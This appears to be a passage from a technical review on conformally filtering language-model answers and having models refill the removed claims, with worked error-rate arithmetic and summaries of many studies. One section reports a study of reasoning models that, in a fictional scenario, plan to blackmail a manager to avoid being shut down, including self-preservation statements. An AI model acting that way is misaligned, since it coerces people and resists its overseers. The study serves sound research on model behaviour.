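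There seems to be no published replication on a model from 2025 or 2026, but work on this step goes by many names, so one could be easy to miss. The nearest test, by Wang and colleagues, used three small open models. When a model continued from text that had been filtered after generation, the share of correct answers that became wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that became correct.

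Newer models also leave less room for improvement. GPT-5-mini's MATH solutions are already entirely correct 81.2% of the time, so even a perfect refill could add at most 19 points. Tie and colleagues found that self-correction methods left DeepSeek-V3 close to its original accuracy on most tasks, which they attribute to the checking already built into the model. Those methods revise whole answers, so this is only indirect evidence about refilling.

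### Why the guarantee doesn't cover the new text

The conformal guarantee covers the claims that the filter retains, but not the claims that the model adds to them.

Let ε be the probability that the retained text contains an error, and let *Q* be the probability that the model introduces at least one error when it completes a sound text. If the model leaves the retained claims as they are, the completed answer is correct with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *Q*). Calibration keeps ε at or below α but doesn't limit *Q*. Suppose that ε is 0.05 and each new claim has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. With four new claims, the answer is correct with probability 0.95 × 0.97⁴, or 84%, and with eight, 74%. When a user sets α to 0.05, 95% is roughly the highest share of completed answers that could be correct under these assumptions, and there is no guaranteed minimum.

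The guarantee still holds for the retained claims if the model copies them unchanged. A program could therefore display retained and new claims differently, so that readers know to check the new ones most carefully.

Filtering the completed answer with the old threshold doesn't extend the guarantee to it. Any wrong claim that survived the first round passed that threshold, and it will pass again if its score stays the same. The new claims come from a different prompt, and Wang and colleagues list prompt changes among the things that can make a calibrated threshold miss its target.

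To calibrate a second filter, the user has to fix the first threshold and put a fresh set of questions through the same filter and refill that later questions will go through. People then label the completed answers, and the user sets a new threshold from those labels. The questions need to be fresh because the original ones determined the first threshold, which makes them different from any later question.

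Even then, the new guarantee covers only the text the second filter keeps, which may also have gaps. A user who wants a guarantee for complete answers could instead give each answer a single score and accept or withhold the whole answer. The labelled answers also provide a direct but imprecise estimate of the error rate. Five errors in 50 completed answers would be compatible with a true rate between 3% and 22%.

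Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, claim a guarantee for a final chain of reasoning that includes rewritten steps. When a step in a scientific solution fails a check, their system generates another from the verified text before it. On PhyX, a physics benchmark, they report that 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid at α = 0.10, but only 50.1% of the answers were correct. Their definition of validity doesn't require a claim to be relevant to the question, so such a guarantee wouldn't show that the problem had been solved.

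### Wording the request

The prompt used by Rubin-Toles and colleagues is only one way to ask for a refill. A user also has to decide whether to mark the gaps, tell the model what was wrong, supply corrections, and let the model change the retained text. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these choices while keeping the rest of the loop the same, so the available evidence comes from related procedures.

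Rubin-Toles and colleagues describe the request as filling in blanks, but their prompt template contains no blanks. In the filtered texts they print, the surviving claims are renumbered, so the numbering doesn't show that any are missing.

This should matter less for coherent text, where in principle no retained claim relies on a missing one and the model can continue from the end. Separate filtering can leave gaps in the middle of an argument, and a marker there would show the model what to reconstruct.

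The graph doesn't always prevent such holes. In one version of the straight-line problem, the coherent text refers to "these two slope equations" after the filter has deleted one of them. A marker would help there, but if a deleted claim belonged to a mistaken approach, marking the gap could lead the model to fill it with another step in that approach.

Naming an error in the new prompt, instead of just deleting the claim, gives the model a chance to avoid it. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ProCo, which checks an answer by hiding a number from the question and asking the model to work it out from the answer. For example, if Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the proposed total is 41, the model should be able to recover the hidden 20. If the check fails, ProCo repeats the question with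 a note that the answer is "likely not" among those already rejected.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ProCo raised accuracy on MATH from 37.9% to 41.5%, while asking the model to criticise and revise its answer lowered it to 27.6%. ProCo also beat a majority vote over three answers on two other benchmarks while using fewer tokens. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the note about rejected answers, because ProCo also has a better way of finding errors and wasn't compared with a version that repeats the question without the note.

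Precise error messages are easier to write when a program can identify the exact error. *ASPIRO* (Vejvar and Fujimoto, 2023) used language models to turn database entries into sentence templates, which should each have one placeholder for the subject and one for the object. If a placeholder was missing or duplicated, the next prompt included the faulty template and a list of its errors. GPT-3 made errors in 719 of 4,299 templates. One retry with GPT-4 reduced this to 351, and up to five retries with GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced it to 239.

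Giving a model the list of its own errors did not always help it fix them. On a smaller set, text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, produced 21 faulty templates, and 21 were still faulty after up to five retries with the same model, compared with 11 when GPT-3.5 Turbo did the retries. In another configuration, text-davinci-003 reduced its own count from 94 to 59 in a single retry. Vejvar and Fujimoto ran each of these tests once and did not test retries without the error list. Still, the results suggest that using a different model for the refill may be worthwhile.

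A score-based filter can't provide messages like these, because a low score doesn't show what is wrong with a claim, or whether anything is. In the Vieta's formulas example, the filter removed twelve correct claims. A prompt that listed them as errors would have steered the model away from a correct solution. With such a filter, plain deletion or a hedged note seems safer than telling the model that the removed claims are false.

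If a person replaces the wrong claim with the right one, the model has fewer new claims to make. In the library problem, a model told that 53 bookmarks remain only has to work out the profit. If each new claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error falls from 19% with two new claims to 10% with one. But someone has to know the correct value, and part of the improvement then comes from that person rather than from re-prompting.

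A model can also propose the correction, but the benefits are less certain. When a template scored poorly for consistency with its data, Vejvar and Fujimoto had a model identify the problem, suggest a fix and write a new version. They kept whichever version scored higher. In one configuration, this reduced individual placeholder errors from 23 to 16, but other measures of quality barely changed. They suspect that the revisions made the templates more general and less informative. Keeping the higher-scoring version protects against bad corrections only to the extent that the score is reliable.

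The "starter work" prompt neither allows nor forbids changes to the retained claims. If the model may change them, it can repair errors that the filter missed, which would otherwise stay in the answer, but it may also make correct claims wrong.

Let ε be the share of retained texts that contain an error, *r* the share of these flawed texts that the model would repair if it had permission, and *s* the share of sound texts that it would spoil. Permission reduces errors only if ε*r* is greater than (1 − ε)*s*. Suppose the model would repair half of the flawed texts. If 10% of the retained texts contain an error, permission helps only if the model spoils fewer than 5.6% of the sound ones. If 5% contain an error, the limit falls to 2.6%, so the case for permission gets weaker as the filter gets stricter.

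Unrestricted revision can easily exceed these limits. On grade-school word problems, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo turned correct answers into wrong ones 9.1% of the time when it criticised and revised its own work, and corrected wrong answers only 7.6% of the time. With ProCo, which asks for a new answer only when its check fails, those rates were 2.5% and 8.2%. This favours telling the model to leave the retained claims unchanged unless it can point to a specific error in one.

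## Checking and refilling while the text is being written

A filter can check each claim as soon as the model writes it, rather than after the whole answer is finished. When a claim fails, the filter can stop the model and have it correct the claim, then continue from the text already verified.

In the library problem, the checker would accept steps 1 and 2 and reject step 3, which has 43 bookmarks left over. The model would rewrite that step and carry on, so it would never write the 15-dollar profit that depended on the mistake. But it would also not yet have written step 4, the correct cost of 28 dollars, which didn't depend on step 3. Stopping early therefore leaves two good steps, while a filter with a dependency graph leaves three. The model still writes fewer steps in total, six instead of seven.

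The loss from stopping early depends on how the claims connect. If every step uses the one before it, nothing after the first error is worth keeping. Wang and colleagues examined 50 solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and found that 45 were chains of this kind.

Checking early can have an arithmetic advantage in a chain of claims. Suppose a solution has five claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The checker catches 80% of wrong claims and rejects 10% of correct ones, and a rewritten claim is as likely to be wrong as a first attempt.

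| Procedure | Solutions with an error | Claims written per solution |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 41% | 5 |
| Finish, cut at the first rejected claim, refill without checking | 24% | about 7.0 |
| Check each claim as it appears, rewrite a rejected claim once | 17% | about 5.9 |

Checking early does better here because the claims that follow a correction also go through the checker. A second round of filtering would narrow the gap.

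Filtering a finished answer makes it possible to use later claims to judge whether an earlier one was sound or mistaken, as one of the risk scores used by Rubin-Toles and colleagues does. A checker that runs during writing has only the text written so far. It also pauses generation at every step, whereas a program can check all the claims in a finished answer at the same time.

### A calibrated rule for stopping

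Wang and colleagues call their version Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning. For each new claim, the program samples five continuations to get an agreement score, and a language model identifies which claims depend on which. A small neural network then rates the whole set of claims written so far. Its inputs are the average, spread, minimum and maximum of the claim scores, and a few numbers describing the shape of the dependency graph. The network learns from labelled solutions to detect sets that contain a false claim.

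Let *B* be the network's risk rating for a set, between 0 and 1. This rating can fall when the model adds a claim, for instance because a well-supported step improves the average. The method therefore adds a fixed penalty λ for every claim:

*S* = *B* + λ × (number of claims)

With invented ratings for the library answer and λ = 0.05, the scores would be:

| Claims so far | Risk *B* | Penalty | Score *S* |
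|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1–2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1–3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 1–4 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 1–5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The score only rises, even though the risk falls twice. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would stop after checking step 3 and keep steps 1 and 2.

For the score to always rise, λ must be at least as large as the biggest drop in *B* per added claim, over all possible questions. Nobody can compute that, so Wang and colleagues start from a value close to the largest drops in their calibration data. A large λ makes the score depend heavily on length. At λ = 0.1, ten claims add one point, which equals the entire range of *B*. Using the highest risk reached so far as the score would also keep it from ever falling, without penalising long solutions.

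Conformal calibration sets the threshold according to the user's goal. To keep no false claim, the user records the score at which the first false claim enters for each flawed calibration solution. For the library answer, that score is 0.60. The threshold has to be low enough that at most a share α of these scores are at or below it. To miss no true claim, the user records the score at which the last true claim enters, here 0.62 at step 4. The threshold then has to be high enough to include a share 1 − α of those scores. A threshold of 0.62 would keep step 4 but also the false step 3, and would drop only step 5.

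The rising score matters mainly for the second goal. A program that stops when the score first crosses the threshold can include a false claim only if the score was still within the threshold when that claim entered, and calibration already limits how often this happens. But if the score could cross the threshold briefly and then fall back, the program might stop before it reached the last true claim.

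In tests at α = 0.10, the rule against false claims kept 35% of the claims on MATH, 27% on GSM8K and 25% on a set of general-knowledge questions. The coherent filter of Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept close to 80% on MATH at the same target. This comparison is rough because the solutions and scoring may have differed, but early stopping seems to discard a lot of usable text. The learned rating didn't help much on MATH, where using the highest risk of any single claim as *B* also met the target and kept 36%.

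When the goal was to keep every true claim, the rule removed only 4% to 10% of claims. This left the model with nearly all of its correct work, but also with about half a false claim per solution on average.

### Rewriting the doubtful step

Wang and colleagues also tested whether stopping early leads to better final answers. When the score crossed the threshold, the same model rewrote the latest step, left the earlier ones unchanged, and then continued. Unlike the refill prompt of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, the rewrite prompt includes the step that failed the check. It also contains a warning that this step "may be unreliable" and an instruction to write one consistent with the earlier steps, though the printed template doesn't include those earlier steps.

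The test used GSM8K and MATH, a target of 80%, and three small open models. The original answers came from a policy that asked for rewrites at random moments, and a third set of answers came from filtering after generation. Wang and colleagues report what share of wrong answers each method repaired and what share of correct answers it spoiled. Those percentages imply the following accuracies:

| Model and benchmark | Original answers | Filtered after generation | Checked during generation |
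|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 51% | 21% | 64% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, GSM8K | 66% | 20% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 52% | 16% | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 18% | 14% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 76% | 40% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues state that their method improves reasoning accuracy by 18.77% on average. This figure is the share of wrong answers repaired minus the share of correct answers spoiled, averaged over the six tests. The average change in accuracy was about 9 points. Because the two shares have different denominators, the figure can be positive even when accuracy falls. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model repaired 10 of 17 wrong answers (59%) and spoiled 15 of 33 correct ones (45%), which counts as a gain of 13 points although the model ended with five fewer correct answers. The method's lead over filtering after generation is a separate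 figure, and was much larger than 18.77%.

The evidence is strongest for Llama on GSM8K, where the method corrected 105 of 500 answers and made 42 correct ones wrong. The other five tests appear to have used 50 questions each, and of these only Qwen3's gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance would explain.

The original answers are a weak baseline, however. Llama 3.1 8B started at 51% on GSM8K, while Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 70.1% on grade-school word problems with a single sample. Rewriting at random moments may have made correct answers wrong, or the strict output format may have interfered. When Wang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a plainer prompt, the DeepSeek model rose from 30% to 56%, whereas with the first prompt it had fallen from 66% to 56%.

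It's also unclear what counted as correct. Wang and colleagues describe the reference answer as one obtained by "randomized rethinking", so they may have compared answers with another model output rather than with the benchmark's answer key.

The poor results for filtering after generation conflict with those of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, whose refilled answers had fewer errors than the originals. Inadequate refilling may explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues print prompts for writing and rewriting steps but none for completing a filtered solution. If the filter removed the final step and the model was not properly prompted to replace it, many correct answers would have become failures.

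Checking during generation saved little computation. With Llama and Qwen3, it used 8% fewer tokens than filtering afterwards, and with DeepSeek under 1% fewer. Both methods have to score the claims and draw the graphs, which probably accounts for much of the computation.

Wang and colleagues also compared the two goals on 59 word problems where the solution went wrong early. Aiming to keep no false claims corrected nine answers and spoiled eight, while aiming to keep every true claim corrected eight and spoiled six. The net gains differ by only one answer, so the comparison doesn't show which goal gives the model a better start.

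Mo and colleagues' system also regenerates steps that fail a check, but it adds little to this evidence. Its accuracy on PhyX is only 0.3 points above DeepSeek-R1's, and the paper reports two different scores for GPT-4 on that benchmark, 43.5% and 45.8%.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

Ordinary prose is most naturally checked one sentence at a time. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) describes Streaming-VR, a system that uses separate models to write, check and correct text. The checker reads the latest sentence together with the corrected text before it. If the sentence fails, another model rewrites it, and the checker moves on to the next one.

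They compared correcting single sentences with rewriting the whole answer whenever any sentence failed. The checker was a version of Mistral 7B trained on true sentences and on sentences into which GPT-4o had inserted false information. GPT-4o also made the corrections. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, both methods raised the factual score of Llama 3.1 8B without reference passages from 23.7 to 29.4. Correcting single sentences took 64 new tokens per answer, and rewriting whole answers took 117. Averaged over models and settings, correcting single sentences used 39.8% fewer new tokens on ASQA and 31.5% fewer on QuoteSum, where answers have to combine quotations from several sources.

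Most of the gain came from having a stronger model make the corrections. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected its own sentences after Mistral had checked them, it scored only 24.3, and when it also did the checking, it scored 23.3. The reported speed advantage, 3.07 seconds per question against 5.98, was also measured with Llama as the corrector, so it comes from a different set-up than the large gain in accuracy.

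Correction made good answers worse, lowering the score of GPT-4o's own answers from 34.8 to 29.4. Ko and colleagues suggest that the system corrected too much, which is plausible because the checker classified only 86.8% of ASQA test sentences correctly. If it was equally accurate on true and false sentences, an answer with four true sentences would have a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. A false alarm in Streaming-VR leads to one unnecessary rewrite, whereas with early stopping it would end the answer.

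Ko and colleagues also argue that an early mistake makes later sentences more likely to be wrong, but they didn't measure how much the error rate rises. They report instead that in 26.3% of flawed answers on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum, every sentence from the first error to the end was false. An answer whose only false sentence is the last one counts automatically. In a four-sentence answer where each sentence independently has an even chance of being false, 4 of the 15 possible patterns with an error would count, or 27%. The ASQA figure could therefore arise without any effect of early errors on later ones. A direct test would compare the error rate of sentences that follow a false sentence with that of sentences that follow a true one.

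The experiment couldn't show the benefit of continuing from corrected text either. The models wrote their full answers before the program split them into sentences, so they wrote the later sentences with the original mistakes still in context.

### Models that fill blanks directly

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it needs special instructions to repair the middle of a text. Other models can hide a few words and predict them again from the text on both sides. In the library answer, such a model could replace 43 and the profit that depends on it without changing the correct cost in step 4.

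The idea is older than today's chat models. *Converge to the Truth* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents VENCE, which corrects single sentences by comparing them with retrieved evidence. Given the false statement that Will Smith starred in *The Truman Show* in 2006, VENCE hides a suspect word or name and has a small language model propose a change. It is more likely to accept changes that read fluently, agree with the evidence according to a fact-checking model, and stay close to the original wording. It repeats this process 20 times.

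A masked diffusion language model generates text by filling in a row of blanks over several steps, in any order. To revise a text, it calculates how probable each token is given all the others. It then blanks any token at or below a probability threshold and predicts it again. The same model does both the filtering and the refilling, without a new prompt.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, tested how well this works on short programs. They took correct programs, replaced between one and five tokens with others of the same kind, such as a plus sign with a minus sign, and kept only the versions that failed their tests. With one wrong token and a threshold of 0.9, Open-dCoder 0.5B repaired 14% of the programs in a single revision step, LLaDA 8B repaired 55% and Dream 7B repaired 78%. After four steps, Open-dCoder's repair rate had risen to 25%, but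 Dream's had fallen to 73%.

The models were poor at finding the error. The wrong token had the lowest probability in the program in only 9% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which scores a masked diffusion model only on its predictions for hidden tokens. The model isn't trained to give a visible but wrong token a low probability, so it may blank correct tokens and keep the mistake.

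Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a short period of extra training before the model is used. They hide some tokens as usual, replace about a tenth of the visible ones with random wrong tokens, and train the model to predict the originals in both places. Correct visible tokens don't count towards the training objective. In a small test that did count them, the model became confident about more tokens, and further revision steps lowered its repair rate instead of raising it.

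With LLaDA 8B, the extra training raised the single-step repair rate from 55% to 73%, while the same amount of ordinary training raised it to 60%. On one benchmark, the wrong token had the lowest probability in 61% of cases after the extra training, compared with 15% after ordinary training. After four steps, however, the advantage in repairs had dropped to one percentage point (62% against 61%). Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this drop to a formatting problem that made the test score some programs as empty.

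Random wrong tokens are also easier to spot than the mistakes models tend to make. When Zhang and colleagues used wrong tokens that the original model considered likely, the specially trained model kept 72% of its four-step advantage in repairs, but only about half of its advantage in ranking the wrong token as the least probable.

Blank-filling diffusion models don't seem to repair programs better than left-to-right models. GPT-4.1 nano, a small left-to-right model from OpenAI, fixed 79% of the programs with one wrong token by writing edits, and 80% by rewriting the whole function. The diffusion models did need fewer sequential steps. They made two passes over the program, while the edits took a median of 30 steps and the full rewrites 89.

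The more serious limitation is that these models revise a text of fixed length, so they can change 43 to 53 but can't insert a missing step. They also failed to repair their own incorrect programs, with or without the extra training. Those programs differed from a correct solution by a median of 59 tokens rather than one, and often needed a different approach, which replacing a few suspect words can't produce.

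## How kept and removed text affects the new text

The refill error rate *q* depends on what the model reads before it writes. Errors that the filter missed can make new errors more likely, and a mistake that the filter removed can return because the question and the model have not changed. The experiments in this section measured these effects on other tasks, so applying the results to refilling takes some inference.

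### Errors left in the context

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "table" stands for 12 and "river" for −30, the right answers are 12 and then −18. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. This measure leaves out inherited errors, as a refill error rate should.

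All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew.

This decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

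Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will tend to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

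Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out their reasoning before each answer. They were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. If other reasoning models behave like Qwen3, self-conditioning should matter less for them than for GPT-4, which wrote the refills in the experiment by Rubin-Toles and colleagues.

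Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. When they told the models to recheck the running total in every turn, Gemma3 did better at first, but the checks used up its context window and its accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks themselves. Shortening the history worked better. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when its prompt contained only the most recent turns, and keeping fewer turns helped more. Dropping older turns suits a running total, where the model needs only the last value, but a proof may rely on a line from much earlier.

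Shortening the history is the closest of these tests to filtering, because it deletes text without correcting it. But it deletes correct answers along with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much selective deletion would help. The errors in these experiments were also in the model's own earlier turns, whereas the "starter work" prompt quotes the retained claims in the user's message. Errors there may have a weaker or stronger effect.

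In a single round, self-conditioning can have little effect on the answer-level error rate, because if the filter leaves an error and the model doesn't repair it, the answer is already wrong, however many mistakes follow. Self-conditioning does raise the claim-level error rate, which leaves more errors to repair in a later round.

Before these tests, Muru Zhang and colleagues had described one way that errors lead to more errors. In their 2023 paper, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, a model commits to a wrong answer and then makes further false claims to justify it. Suppose a model says that 97 is not prime and adds that 97 = 7 × 14. If a filter deletes the first statement but keeps the second, the second can still lead the model to write the first again.

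Some evidence comes from less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed AI agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. They made these judgments by hand and without a control group, so the results can't establish that earlier errors caused later ones.

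### Harm from extra text

Some of the harm attributed to errors may come from the amount of text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested wrong text and irrelevant text separately. Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count and either copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. With nothing added to the prompt, the count was correct in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

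Serval then changed one count in the model's history to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This is inheritance rather than self-conditioning, because the model kept adding one correctly to a wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

The count also went wrong in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of unrelated prose and made-up codes before each record, although errors in copying and adding did not clearly increase. A list of the codes already seen reduced errors in spotting repeats, but it also made the count wrong in every run.

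A follow-up with 20 runs of 200 steps tested whether a reminder could prevent the damage:

| Text added before each record | Runs with a wrong count | Share of lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and one reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
| Irrelevant block and a reminder of the true count every time | 0 of 20 | 0% |

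The single reminder was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received it, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, and four of those eight later went wrong again.

Serval's results suggest that a refill prompt should leave out unnecessary commentary and restate the key values just before the request. In the library problem, those values would be 168 bookmarks bought, 115 given away and 28 dollars spent. However, Serval tested one small model on one artificial task, and the reminders came from a program with access to the true count. A filter may not have a source that reliable.

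### Removed ideas that return

Deleting a claim doesn't remove what led the model to write it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how persistently an idea comes back, which they call its resilience. Their procedure works on a model's written reasoning:

1. Choose a sentence, cut the reasoning just before it, and have the model continue from there.
2. In the new text, find the sentence closest in meaning to the removed one, using a numerical similarity score.
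3. If the score is above a threshold, cut the reasoning at that sentence and continue again. If not, stop.

The resilience score is the number of times the idea survives. Macar and colleagues applied the procedure to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They started from reasoning that ended in blackmail.

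In slides on *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) report that statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, with scores of about 1 to 4. Sentences that formed a plan or identified something to use as leverage had higher scores, meaning they were harder to remove. Keeping planning content out also changed the final decision more than removing self-preservation content, which had almost no effect.

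If an idea has the same chance of returning after each removal, an average score of 1 means that it returns half the time, and a score of 4 means four times out of five. On that assumption, even ideas in the least persistent type of sentence often returned after being deleted once. However, the threshold for counting a return was lenient. It was the median similarity score, which half of the sentence pairs used to calculate it exceeded, so some of the apparent returns may have been only loosely related sentences. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing types of sentence than for estimating how often ideas return.

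When a filter deletes mistakes without explanation, some are therefore likely to come back, and mistakes in plans more often than those in passing remarks. No one seems to have measured resilience for errors in mathematics. A slip such as 168 − 115 = 43 would probably come back less often than a misreading of the question, such as taking 5 bookmarks to be the total for all 23 pupils, because the model reads the same question again in the second call and may misread it in the same way.

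A filter also differs from this procedure because it keeps claims that come after the deleted one, and these can lead the model to repeat the deleted claim. If the filter deletes step 3 of the library answer but keeps step 5, the model can still get the incorrect 43 from the line about sales. A dependency graph should prevent this particular failure.

A model can also recover removed content when the remaining steps overlap with it. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems for as long as the model could still reach the answer. In five reasoning models, between 18% and 31% of the steps were enough on average. They also found that a model can often recover from the loss of a single step by using the others. This helps when the filter has removed a correct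 claim by mistake. It may also help the model rebuild a wrong idea, but the study covered only correct solutions.

It is hard to judge from the text which deletions will make a difference. When Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether individual steps were important or removable, it was right at most 60% of the time.

Telling the model to take another route may help, depending on where the instruction appears. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, cut failed solutions by Qwen3 4B at various points and had it continue. Adding either "Solve with a different way." or the word "turtle" to the model's own unfinished text barely changed its success rate. The success rate was substantially higher when either text came as a new message from the user. A note about a removed claim is therefore probably better placed in the user's request than among the retained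 claims. Neither text identified the error, so the experiment doesn't show whether naming it would help more.

Macar and colleagues got mixed results when they inserted sentences into a model's reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no effect on what the model wrote next, compared with 11.4% of sentences the model had generated at that point. On MATH problems the order reversed, with 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the model's own having no effect. A model may therefore be more likely to use a handwritten correction in mathematics than in open-ended decisions.

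### True claims that belong to a wrong approach

A filter that removes false claims can leave a bad plan intact, because every step so far may be true. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) describes a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from two true facts: the number has five base-16 digits, and four binary digits can represent any base-16 digit. It multiplies five by four and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the first zero doesn't count. A filter that deleted the 20 would keep both facts, and a model asked to continue from them could easily make the same mistake again.

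Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences stating a plan or reconsidering an earlier step changed a reasoning model's final answers more than calculations or recalled facts did. They studied 20 solutions by a 14-billion-parameter model. For a given sentence, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations with the sentence present and 100 with a sentence of different meaning in its place. A retained plan is therefore likely to influence the refill more than a retained calculation.

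*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first reasoning step disproportionately influences the final answer in the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. This could be a drawback of coherent filtering, which tends to keep the opening of a solution because later claims depend on it. If the opening is true but unhelpful, the filter keeps the text that most strongly commits the model to the wrong approach.

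*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the closest test of continuing from sound text. It cuts failed solutions after the last valid segment and samples several continuations. Some continuations reach the correct answer, so the retained text did not prevent a solution in those cases. In other cases, every continuation fails. The retained text may have held the model to a bad approach, or the problem may have been too hard. Fresh attempts from the question alone would help to distinguish these explanations, because some should succeed if the retained text was the obstacle.

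### When a fresh start is better

Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that how much text the model keeps affects whether its continuation succeeds. They cut failed solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples they show, the success rate was high for early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The texts were unfiltered, so later cuts kept more errors as well as more commitment to one approach. With a fixed limit on total solution length, later cuts also left less room to finish.

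Their full method trains a small network to choose where to cut the text, keeps everything before that point, and adds the user message "Resolve this concisely." Averaged over four models and six benchmarks, accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 37.1% for ordinary fresh attempts. Part of this gain may come from the request for brevity, which would help a model that was about to run out of space. Showing that the retained text helped would require fresh attempts with the same request.

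Kept text can also make the new text worse. *Re²* (2026) compares continuing from the opening of an incorrect solution with reasoning from scratch, and finds cases where continuing is much less successful. To address this, the paper proposes training the model to abandon an unpromising attempt and solve the problem again.

The choice between continuing and restarting also depends on why an attempt is unfinished. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) divides a proof into discovering a strategy and carrying it out. If *s*(*k*) is the chance of solving a problem within *k* blocks of computation, continuing for *h* more blocks raises this chance by *s*(*k* + *h*) − *s*(*k*), while restarting the unsolved attempts raises it by (1 − *s*(*k*)) × *s*(*h*).

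Suppose that a model without a strategy has a 50% chance of finding one in each block, and that half of all strategies produce a proof in the block where the model finds them. Out of 100 attempts, 25 succeed in the first block, 25 have an unfinished strategy and 50 have none. The best use of a second block depends on the unfinished strategies:

| Unfinished strategies | Extra proofs from continuing | Extra proofs from restarting |
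|---|---|---|
| All succeed with one more block | 37.5 | 18.75 |
| All are dead ends | 12.5 | 18.75 |

The first-block success rate is the same in both cases, so the user can't use it to decide which choice is better. Hasan and colleagues therefore also measured how well models complete a proof when given a short sketch of a correct strategy. GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 such proofs within one block and only six more within eight blocks. Extra computation made more difference to how well Claude Opus 4.8 carried out a strategy than it did for GPT-5.5.

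They then compared continuing with restarting on 57 olympiad-level problems. Always restarting worked better for Muse Spark 1.2 and GPT-5.5, while always continuing worked better for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. They observed the results of continuing but estimated those of restarting from separate runs. A rule that chose between the two for each problem did only modestly better than each model's best fixed policy. In every attempt, the model criticised and revised its own proof without an outside filter, so continuing might compare better with restarting if the text were filtered.

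*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues for restarting when a user corrects a misunderstood requirement, because the plan, the choice of files and the partly written code still follow the earlier interpretation even after the correction appears in the conversation. The argument rests on how such work is organised, not on a measured comparison. It still suggests a sensible rule for refilling, which is to repair a local slip but start again when the mistake is in the plan or the reading of the question.

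### Signs of a bad refill

A user can look for these problems by logging which claims the filter removed, which it kept and what the model added in each round.

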